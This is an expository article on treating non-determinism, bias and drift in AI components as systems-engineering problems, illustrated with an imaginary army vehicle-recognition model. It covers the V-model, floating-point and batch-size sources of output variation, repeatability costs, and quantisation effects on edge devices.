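# Non-determinism, bias and model drift as systems engineering problems in AI deployed from edge to cloud

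## What makes an AI component different from ordinary software?

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing, building and maintaining things too complicated for any single speciality, such as aircraft, satellites and power grids. NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, defines a system as a combination of elements that together produce a needed capability. These elements include people, facilities and procedures as well as hardware and software. The discipline developed around components that engineers could specify, test and then trust until somebody changed them.

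Builders of weapons, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices now also use AI components, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An AI-enabled system combines one or more AI components with hardware, ordinary software and operators. Engineers who put AI components into service face non-determinism (the same model gives different outputs on the same input), bias (errors fall more heavily on some conditions or groups than on others) and drift (performance changes as the world changes after deployment). Armed forces have to deal with all three at once, on small devices in the field and in large data centres.

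An imaginary army wants two versions of a model that recognises vehicles in aerial images. The model's developers collect many thousands of photographs, people mark the vehicles in them, and a training program adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the marks. The smaller version runs on a drone, at the edge, meaning on or near the device that senses and acts. The larger version runs in the cloud, in a data centre that receives the drone's images over a network. The figures given for this example below are also imaginary.

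### How engineers get from a wish to a working system

The work begins with requirements, which state what the system must do, such as "the system shall find at least 95 of every 100 trucks." Such a requirement means little without the operating conditions, which are the stated range of places, weather, sensors, tasks and adversaries in which the system has to work. Some standards call this range the operational design domain.

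Next, engineers decompose the system into airframe, camera, radio, recognition model and operator's display. They give each part its share of the requirements and keep dividing until a team can build or buy each piece. They then integrate the pieces into subsystems and the subsystems into the whole. Integration needs its own care because accidents often arise from unforeseen interactions between components that each work as specified. The textbook chapter *Safety* makes this point and adds that engineers can build a safe system from unreliable components if the design includes mechanisms that catch the failures. The use of AI components in dangerous settings depends heavily on this possibility.

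Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements. NASA wants proof for each "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in real operating conditions. If a drone's model is required to find 95 trucks in 100 and does so, it passes verification, but it would still fail validation if the unit using it needed to tell ambulances from missile launchers.

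Sustainment is all the work that keeps a system fit for use after delivery. For ordinary software, this means repairs and upgrades under configuration control, which means that engineers record an approved baseline of specifications and drawings, and any departure from it requires a decision. For an AI component, sustainment also includes monitoring, retraining and renewed approval.

Engineers draw this sequence as a V. Requirements and design run down the left arm in increasing detail, building is at the bottom, and testing runs up the right arm from single components to the complete system. Each level of testing checks the work against the specification at the same level on the left arm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the purpose as finding errors early, because late ones cost far more to repair. In a Defense Acquisition University chart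 reproduced by NASA, a project has spent only about 15% of its money by the end of design, but the design has already committed about 75% of the lifetime cost. These proportions vary between projects.

Such methods have an impressive record. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, a rate at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Pilots, regulators and maintenance crews also contributed to that figure, so it is not due to the V-model alone, but it does explain why engineers are reluctant to give the method up.

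### The premises, and what learning does to them

The method leans on three premises that seldom need stating for ordinary software:

- The same input gives the same output, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow.
- The specification defines what is correct, so a tester can hold the output against it.
- Nothing changes unless someone changes it, so an approval stays good until the next modification.

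*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) lists similar premises for software development: determinism, code as the single source of truth, and testing against a specification. The preprint synthesizes earlier literature and reports no experiment of its own, but its light formal treatment is useful because it shows where each premise fails.

Learning from data affects repeatability least, because it does not by itself make a model's output vary. If the army shows the drone's model the same photograph twice, with the same weights, hardware and software, the model will usually give the same answer. Output can still vary, for example when parallel processors add numbers in a different order or when a system that generates text uses deliberate randomness, and this variation can matter a good deal.

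The premise about specification is even weaker, because nobody knows how to write down, in terms a machine could check, what it means for an image to contain a car. The National Academies committee concludes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and that this specification will always be incomplete, since no one can photograph every truck in every light from every angle. Safety then depends on the model handling cases that fall between its examples. If the training data include a truck at nine in the morning and the same truck at noon, the model ought to give a sensible answer at half past ten. The committee informally calls this "interpolating" and warns that it is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms. Mathematical methods can certify a model against certain small changes to the pixels, but they do not scale to large networks, so verification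 has to rely on testing.

Alenezi's notation makes plain what testing then amounts to. Let *c* be a configuration of the system and *B(c)* its behaviour. The engineer chooses an evaluation set *D*, some measures *mⱼ* (the share of trucks missed, say, or the time per image) and a limit *τⱼ* for each. The configuration is acceptable if

mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for every j.

An AI component is correct if its configuration lies within an acceptable region, and an engineer has to judge this from a finite sample. A test is sound here if it passes an unacceptable configuration with probability at most δ, for some small δ. Tests of ordinary software also cover only a sample of possible inputs, but the tester can often read the code and reason about the untested ones. Several million weights offer almost no basis for such reasoning.

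Lastly, ordinary software engineering assumes that nothing changes unless someone changes it. In Alenezi's account, a configuration comprises code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the features computed from it, the model's weights, any prompts and the computing environment. Behaviour depends on all of them, so an engineer who controls only the code controls only part of the system. Even controlling all of them would not be enough, because a configuration that was acceptable in June may be unacceptable in December, with no file changed, if snow has fallen or the enemy has repainted its trucks. Alenezi therefore treats acceptability as a condition to maintain continuously after release, and the specification as open to revision.

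Other engineered systems also depend on their environment. A bridge built for yesterday's lorries becomes unsafe when lorries get heavier, and the National Academies committee notes that a conventional safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) holds only in environments like those the designers considered. A learned component differs because its dependence on the environment is not written down anywhere. The bridge's load limit is on a drawing, whereas the vehicle model may have come to rely on the colour of the soil without its developers knowing.

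### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

Much of the literature calls AI non-deterministic without further explanation, but the term covers at least three different properties. The vehicle model could have any of them without the others.

*Varying output* is non-determinism in the strict sense. The same model, given the same image, detects a truck on one run and no truck on the next. *Unpredictable output* is repeatable but hard to foresee. The model always produces the same output for a given photograph, but a slightly different photograph, perhaps with a shadow across the bonnet, produces a different one, and an engineer could not have predicted this by inspecting the weights. *Condition-dependent behaviour* means that the error rate changes with the operating conditions, so that the model performs well over desert and badly in fog.

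Engineers can use different tests to distinguish output that varies between runs, unpredictable output and condition-dependent behaviour. Running one image a thousand times through a frozen model reveals only variation between runs. Unpredictable output shows up only across many different images, and condition-dependent behaviour only when someone sorts the results by weather, terrain or sensor. The remedies also differ, since fixing the order of arithmetic may remove variation between runs but will not help a model that fails in fog.

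Non-determinism, where the same input can produce different outputs, is often confused with other properties of AI components. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, describe learned components as inherently non-deterministic, data-driven and without formal guarantees, as if these properties always occurred together. Alenezi calls AI-enabled systems probabilistic because their outputs depend on learned parameters and, in generative models, on random sampling, but only the sampling makes outputs vary for the same input. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, observes that most work on requirements and testing assumes software whose algorithms "perform the same way for every use", but her main concern is brittleness, the tendency of a model to fail on data slightly unlike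 its training data. Brittleness concerns unpredictability and the conditions in which a model is used, so even a perfectly repeatable model can suffer from it severely.

The distinction between varying output and condition-dependent behaviour also helps with a disagreement inside the profession. In *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) magazine, Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle report that many colleagues find the alarm about AI overblown, or at least misdirected. They point out that aerospace and defence systems have used non-deterministic, algorithmic decision-making for decades. This is a strong answer to concerns about varying output but a much weaker one to concerns about condition-dependent behaviour, and the three authors grant that models can perform very well and still be fragile when the context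 changes.

Bias and drift mostly belong in that category. Bias is systematic error that affects some conditions, objects or groups of people more than others. The usual measure is the subgroup gap, the difference in an error rate between one part of the data and another. The vehicle model is biased if it misses 2 trucks in 100 against sand and 20 in 100 against snow.

Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs. It can alter the model's performance. In Cummings's example, a model with outdated training data labels a school as a weapons facility.

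The two can combine. Suppose the army tests its model on 1,000 trucks, 900 on sand and 100 on snow. The model misses 18 of the trucks on sand and 20 of those on snow, or 3.8% overall, which meets a requirement that allows 5%. Then the unit moves north, where half the trucks it looks for are on snow. The miss rate rises to 11%, so the system no longer meets its requirement, even though its weights are the same and every output is repeatable.

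### What has to change in the V-model

The National Academies committee goes through the V model phase by phase. It proposes starting with a catalogue of scenarios that together cover the operating conditions, including attacks the system must withstand, rather than a single average over all the data. For each scenario and each learned component, the designers then state how much training data they need and along which dimensions it must vary. To find the amount, they collect a trial set, plot accuracy against the quantity of data, and use this learning curve to estimate what a given accuracy would cost. The target is a compromise between the price of data, the errors that remain and the expense of catching those errors elsewhere in the system.

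The committee also wants each learned component, such as the recognition model, to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm at inputs unlike anything in training. It wants a further detector to detect when the system has left its operating conditions. Both are hard to specify. Once developers have collected examples of something novel, they will usually want to train on them, and then the examples are no longer novel. The detector of operating conditions may itself be a learned component that makes errors.

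During implementation, the developers collect the data, train the model and sort its uncertainty into two kinds. Some comes from too little data, and more data will reduce it. The rest comes from noise, bad labels or things the camera cannot see, and may require a better sensor or be impossible to reduce. The component must also give calibrated probabilities, meaning that 99 in 100 of the detections it gives a probability of 0.99 should be right. Other parts of the system can then respond to uncertain detections, for instance by sending the drone back for a second look. Training should weight errors by the harm they do, so that the model does not become more accurate on common scenes by failing on rare and dangerous ones.

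Verification then measures performance within each scenario, which would have exposed the army's trouble with snow. The committee wants a separate team to do this with its own data. Validation must also rule out shortcuts. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear, and it would have scored well on a test set where bears and snow also appeared together.

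Estimates of how well a novelty detector works assume that the novelties in the test resemble those the system will meet in use, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment. The committee therefore adds an outer loop to the V-model for systems in open environments. Operators detect and characterise new things in the field, engineers collect data on them and retrain the system, and it goes back into service. Conventional practice already included maintenance and, more recently, rapid development cycles, but here the loop becomes part of the safety argument.

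An expert committee proposed these approaches and describes them as promising rather than proven. It found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across operating conditions.

How much of the V has to change is open to argument. Szajnfarber et al., in the INCOSE issue, suggest that a purpose-built system whose model parameters are frozen before delivery can perhaps be treated much like a traditional one at acceptance testing, and that the differences lie in design and after deployment. This seems right for the test procedure, because a frozen model is a fixed object that a test team can examine like any other. However, the test result applies only to conditions that the test data represent.

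There is wider agreement that testing cannot end at acceptance. The Systems Engineering Research Center, a university centre that works for the Pentagon, held a workshop with the US Army in September 2025. Its report, SERC (2025), calls for the same safety rigour as for other mission-critical equipment and for continuous testing throughout a system's life. The organisers drafted part of this workshop summary with Google's Gemini, so its exact wording deserves little weight. The Pentagon's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, likewise says designers should use test results as they work.

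Szajnfarber and her colleagues also limit their claim. In a drone, they note, physics tends to damp erratic behaviour and most of the people at the controls are trained. A generative model that people of widely varying experience query directly has neither protection. The small vehicle model, frozen and installed in an airframe, fits the reassuring drone case fairly well. The larger model in the data centre fits it less well if its owners replace it every few weeks or let analysts query it in plain language.

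## Why can the same model answer the same input differently?

Suppose the army lets its analysts question the larger model in the data centre in plain language. One analyst sends an aerial image, asks how many missile launchers are in the convoy, and gets the answer "two". A minute later, with the model's weights unchanged, a colleague sends the same image and question and gets "two, possibly three".

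Engineers understand the causes quite well. Some of the variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from how computers round numbers combined with how a busy server divides its work among processors.

### Deliberate chance

Most models that answer in plain language are language models, which produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

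pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Another piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then scores the candidates for the next position.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a small case. An agent is a language model that can act by calling other software, and this one handles refunds. Its next token can start one of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The temperature then determines the probabilities:

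| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for details | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A decoder that samples draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and turn the customer away in about two. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token every time instead. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no chance, but it can make text repetitive, which is one reason developers often prefer to sample.

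Even sampling is repeatable in principle, because the decoder gets its random numbers from an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal prove this by induction. Two copies of a model that start with the same text and the same seed compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token, so they begin the next step in the same state. The proof assumes that equal texts always produce exactly equal scores, which isn't true on many of the servers people use.

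### Rounding

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation: a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Any digits that do not fit are lost. If a machine kept three decimal digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example and a more extreme one:

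(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the upper line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 disappears. On the lower line, the two large numbers cancel first, and the 0.1 survives. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. The company took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

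Shorter number formats produce larger rounding errors. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as 1 and FP32 stores with an error of less than one part in ten million.

Rounding alone cannot explain why the two analysts got different answers. A machine that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so the order must have changed between runs.

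### Batch size

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once. Some GPU operations depend on which calculation finishes first, but running a language model does not normally require any of them. A popular explanation for varying answers is that GPUs add up partial results in whatever order they finish, which changes the total from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give an explanation of this kind. Thinking Machines calls it incomplete, citing a test in which multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit.

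The company traces the variation to batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and computes them together to use its processors efficiently. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch has fewer sums than cores, so the software splits each sum to keep the cores busy. It might divide 1,000 numbers among four cores, 250 each, and then combine the four subtotals. This is mathematically equivalent, but the additions happen in a different order, so the rounding errors differ.

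The analyst's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Only the size of the batch matters, and no information from their requests leaks into hers. The effect also occurs on servers built on processors other than GPUs, since they batch requests too.

Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Its operators can fairly call it deterministic, because the same set of simultaneous requests will always produce the same answers. The analyst controls only one of those requests, so she can send the same one twice and get different answers. A requirement that "the same input shall give the same output" must therefore specify whether "input" means one user's request or the whole set of requests the server is processing.

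### How one token changes a whole text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the top token usually scores well above the others. When softmax chooses between only two tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability, p, by about p(1 − p) times the change in the gap. That factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same rounding difference changes the probability about 25 times as much in the first case as in the second.

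Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test questions 50 times each, in batches of 2 to 16 with other, randomly chosen questions, on four models and four kinds of processor. The scores varied by similar amounts across all the models and processors. Token probabilities varied appreciably only when they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. Over the 50 runs, the probability varied by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, and by 5% or more for only about 1%.

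Two runs of the same model on the same input start to diverge where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead, so the first run produced "know" and the second produced "have". From then on the model is continuing two different texts, and each new token adds to the difference.

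In *LLM-42*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how soon a model's answers to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests through a model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then while the server was handling other traffic, and fixed each answer at 512 tokens. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first differing token, however, most differed again almost immediately. Token-by-token comparison is strict, because one extra word can shift everything after it out of alignment even if the meaning is unchanged.

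Thinking Machines sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

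Both birthplaces are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. Small differences matter more in an agent's output, because other software acts on its exact words. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, one version of a database query selects customers whose status is "active" and another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by only a few tokens, but they return different lists of people, and the agent's next actions depend on the list it receives.

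### How much the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the variation affects how often a model is right. They used greedy decoding to run four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran the tests on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated everything in three number formats: BF16, FP32 and FP16, another 16-bit format, which keeps 10 binary digits of the fraction.

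The study's most striking result comes from a small model trained to reason at length before answering. On a set of problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. But the set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so the BF16 figure amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. A model that doesn't reason at length had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on the AIME problems.

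The text of the answers varied far more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The average score on a large test can therefore stay nearly constant while the text of almost every answer changes. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer comparing two models, but less so for an analyst with a single question, because answers that change from right to wrong can be offset in the average by others that change from wrong to right.

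The reasoning model's answers also varied in length. On the AIME problems in BF16, the length of its answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Longer answers take longer to produce, so a system could meet a deadline on one run and miss it on the next with the same question and weights.

The evidence on which settings make the variation worse is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches and with four GPUs instead of two, but Fu and colleagues found that it grew with batch size. Their different methods may explain the conflict. At each batch size, Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used one processor and changed the other questions in the batch. Engineers cannot yet rely on a simple rule such as keeping batches small.

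### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the addition routines so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If a sum is too long for one core, the routines split it into pieces of a fixed length instead of a fixed number of pieces. When the company repeated the Feynman experiment with these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical.

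The fix made the server slower. The company timed it on a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, running on one GPU. The ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The company had made little effort to optimise either repeatable version.

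SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers, has since adopted the same approach, and Gond and colleagues measured how much it slows the server. When every answer had to be repeatable, the server produced between 24% and 36% fewer tokens per second, depending on the workload. Even one request for a repeatable answer could slow the others, because its whole batch had to go through the slower routines. The server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests in a batch, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

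Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking answers afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal, fast way.
2. The same model recomputes those tokens together, in a batch whose size never changes, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The server releases the tokens up to the first disagreement. At that point it takes the token from the check, throws away the rest of the stretch and carries on from there.

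The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, because the stored ones could carry rounding differences into later tokens. Checking is fast because a model can process many existing tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones in sequence. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the ordinary server. In the worst workload, with every request repeatable, the server recomputed about 11% of the tokens. Gond and colleagues tested only one model, of 8 billion weights, and compared their system with routines that other engineers may still speed up. The result still suggests that an organisation could limit the extra computation for repeatability to the requests that need it.

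Yuan and colleagues tried greater precision instead. Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Greater precision makes near-ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and up to 3.4% of answers still differed between set-ups.

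Adding numbers in a fixed order eliminates variation between runs, but only on a given combination of hardware and software. Thinking Machines says that a different GPU or software version may produce different numbers. A fixed order therefore does not guarantee that an army's drone and data centre will give the same answer, because they use different chips and the drone may run a compressed version of the model.

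### Training the same model twice

These experiments used models whose weights were already fixed. Training is a separate source of variation. It usually starts with random weights and presents the examples in a random order, so running the same training program twice with different seeds will usually produce two different models.

Ahmed and Lofstead (2022), in *Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning*, showed how much accuracy can vary between training runs. They trained 100 small neural networks on a set of 303 heart-disease records. The worst classified 38% of its test cases correctly and the best 82%, with an average of 64%. Each run also reshuffled the records and trained on only 30% of them, so the spread reflects the choice of records as well as the seed. When they kept the test records fixed, accuracy still ranged from 49% to 82%. A simpler statistical method,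 naive Bayes, gave the same accuracy in all 100 runs on each of two other data sets. These data sets are tiny, so we can infer little from the percentages about a modern vision model trained on many thousands of images.

A gap that wide at least shows up in testing. Differences between versions with the same test score are worse because the test doesn't reveal them. If the army trained its vehicle model ten times with different seeds, each version might miss 4 trucks in 100 on a test set photographed almost entirely over sand. Over snow, one version might miss 6 in 100 and another 20. The training program could not identify the better one because both fitted the data equally well. One may have learned to detect trucks by their shape, and the other by their contrast with pale ground.

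Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally good models training produces. The random seed may determine how the model behaves on inputs the training examples don't cover. An army that trains one model, tests it over sand and deploys it has unknowingly left the choice of model to chance. Training several versions with different seeds and comparing them over snow would reveal the difference, but only if someone thought to test over snow.

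### Can engineers control all of it?

Some researchers regard irreproducibility in machine learning as mainly a failure of control. On this view, anyone can rebuild the same model and get the same answers if the developer records the seeds, data, settings and software. Ahmed and Lofstead wrote a small tool on this principle that intercepts a program's requests for random numbers, saves the seed on the first run and reuses it on every later run. They conclude that controlling these numbers will "ensure the reproducibility of ML models."

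A program that follows the same steps with the same numbers must reach the same result. Much of the variation that people attribute to the mysterious nature of AI comes from a random seed that nobody recorded. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues, 2022) opens with a similar diagnosis, that researchers mostly blame irreproducible results on poor methods and a failure to account for variation from the algorithms and their implementations.

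But Ahmed and Lofstead ran their experiments on a CPU and left GPUs and parallel computing, where saved seeds are not enough, for later work. Determined AI (2018), which sells software for training models, reported that repeated training runs on a GPU gave slightly different results even when it controlled the random numbers. It attributed the differences to the GPU's standard library of neural-network routines. It got identical results only by training without the GPU on a single thread, which would be impractically slow for a large model. Fu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same image-recognition network, trained repeatedly under identical settings, ended up with substantially different weights.

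Fixing one cause and leaving the others does not help much either. *Sources of Irreproducibility* (2024), a set of lecture slides, repeats a warning by Zhuang and colleagues that removing the noise from one layer of hardware or software does not reliably stabilise training. The slides add that changing two layers at once did not seem to make the results vary more than changing one. If that holds generally, a single uncontrolled difference can cause most of the variation.

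Saving the random seed is not always enough to make a model's output repeatable. Thinking Machines asked a model about Feynman 1,000 times using greedy decoding, which draws no random numbers, and still got 80 different texts. The company traced the differences to the effect of batch size, removed that effect without altering the model, and then got the same text every time. This supports the broader argument that variation between runs comes from the software and hardware that run a model, and that engineers who control all of it can eliminate the variation.

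A customer who rents a model over a network cannot choose the batch size, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually cannot remove variation in the answers from a service someone else manages. The provider may also replace the hardware or the model. An army that needs repeatable answers has to run the servers itself or write the requirement into the contract, including who pays for the lost speed.

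Agents' runs are even harder to repeat because their input includes information from outside the model. An agent that queries a live database on Monday and again on Tuesday may get different records, regardless of the model's settings. To repeat the run, engineers have to freeze the database or replay the records it returned on Monday.

### What repeatability is good for

Reproducible output is most clearly useful for debugging. An engineer who changes one thing and sees a different output wants to know whether the change caused it. Gond and colleagues note that some software faults appear only with particular batches and are very hard to find if every run differs. Regression tests, in which developers rerun a stored set of inputs after each modification, also depend on reproducible output. If an unmodified system can give 80 different answers to the same input, a new answer after a modification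 doesn't show that the modification caused it.

Repeatability can help with training too. Developers often improve a language model by having it generate answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights to favour the good ones. The software that generates the answers usually rounds differently from the software that adjusts the weights. In a test by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company made the two calculations identical, but also when it used a standard statistical correction, which does not need repeatable software.

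Reconstructing incidents may matter most to a military user. If the army's model reports a launcher where there was an ambulance, investigators will want to run the case again. Hydari and Iqbal list what investigators would need from the logs, including the exact text that reached the model, the results of any searches or database queries, and the decoder's settings. Even with these records, a replay may not reproduce the error if the original answer depended on a batch size that nobody recorded.

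Nobody knows in advance which request will lead to an accident, so an operator who wants exact replays needs repeatability switched on for every request that could cause one. This weakens the argument for making only a few answers repeatable. Gond and colleagues expect that few requests will need repeatability, mainly evaluations, audits and regression tests, which seems right for most commercial uses. Storing every output is cheaper and preserves what the model told the analyst, but it does not let investigators rerun the case with one detail changed.

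A repeatable answer can still be wrong. With a fixed order of addition and greedy decoding, both of the army's analysts would get the answer "two", and both would be wrong if the convoy had three launchers. The agreement could mislead them, since people tend to trust a figure that comes out the same every time.

Repeatability can also hide useful information. When "two" and "three" are almost equally probable, analysts can at least see from the differing answers that the model has no firm basis for choosing. Greedy decoding on repeatable software would hide this by returning the slightly more probable count every time. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several answers and reporting the spread where there is enough computing power, and using greedy decoding in FP32 where a single run has to suffice. Fu and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computing power, reading the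 token probabilities from one run and looking for near ties. The army could keep the answer repeatable and also send the image to a human analyst whenever the leading counts are nearly tied. That would catch cases where the model's probabilities are close, but not those where it gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%.

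## What changes when a model runs at the edge instead of in the cloud?

Engineers can make a model repeat its answers exactly on one combination of hardware and software, but the army uses at least two. It trained its vehicle model in a data centre, on processors that draw hundreds of watts each. The drone has perhaps 15 watts, a few gigabytes of memory and a different camera from those that took the training photographs. To run the model on the drone, the engineers store its numbers less precisely, delete parts of it, translate it for another chip and connect it to the new camera. Each step can change the model's answers, although people still call the result "the same model".

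### Fewer bits per number

Models usually come out of training with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, while many small chips work fastest with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Quantisation is the conversion from one to the other. In its simplest form, the engineers choose a step size s and replace each number x with

q = round(x / s)

The chip calculates with q, and s × q approximates x. If the values in some part of the model run from 0 to 6, the step s is about 0.024. If one value in a million reaches 60, the engineers can either widen the range, which makes the step ten times coarser for all the other values, or keep the range and let the 60 be recorded as 6.

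They set these ranges by running sample images through the model and recording the values, a step called calibration. A calibration mistake produces no error message. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a very small detector, with about 22,000 weights, that finds people in drone video. With good calibration, the 8-bit version scored 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.702 for the original. Estimating the ranges with a running average instead averaged out the rare large values that determine the size of each box, and the score fell to 0.361.

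Even when calibration goes well, quantisation can change the balance between kinds of error, so a team that checks only one metric can miss a loss in performance. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a ship detector to a chip intended for satellites. Precision, the share of detections that are right, rose slightly from 85.4% to 86.4%. Recall, the share of vessels that the detector finds, fell from 83.8% to 76.1%, so it missed 394 vessels in the test set instead of 267.

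Much of this loss was recoverable. The detector reports a vessel only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, here 0.30, and the 8-bit version gave lower confidence than the original did to three quarters of the vessels that both found. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 cut the share of missed vessels from 24% to 17%, close to the original's 16%, but caused more false alarms. A threshold tuned in the data centre may therefore be wrong for the drone.

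Engineers also can't assume that quantization will reduce accuracy equally across architectures. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) applied the same 8-bit conversion to four mammogram classifiers. Two lost more than 6 percentage points of accuracy and the other two lost 1 or 2. The study is small, and accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the exact ranking means little.

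### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Compressing a model can change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six methods of quantisation and seven sets of questions, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One method, which stored the weights in 8 bits but kept the intermediate results in 16, caused hardly any flips.

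When quantisation changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers that become right roughly offset the right answers that become wrong, even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Quantisation mostly changes answers where this gap is small, and the gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. In one model with 70 billion weights, it averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. When they quantised this model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least a one in three chance of becoming right, and usually somewhat more, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

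The same group found that pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers to make a model smaller, has a similar effect. As they removed more of a model's last layers, flips increased almost linearly while accuracy barely changed. Harder questions and smaller models also produced more flips, which is a problem for a drone that has to recognise camouflaged vehicles with a small model.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but the same pattern appears in later work. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of a model with 0.6 billion weights was almost as accurate as the original (49.5% against 49.6%), but 5.0% of its answers were different. A copy with about 6 bits per weight also kept its accuracy, but 15.8% of its answers differed from the 8-bit copy's. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8%. The percentages of changed answers are not directly comparable with Dutta's,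 which leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

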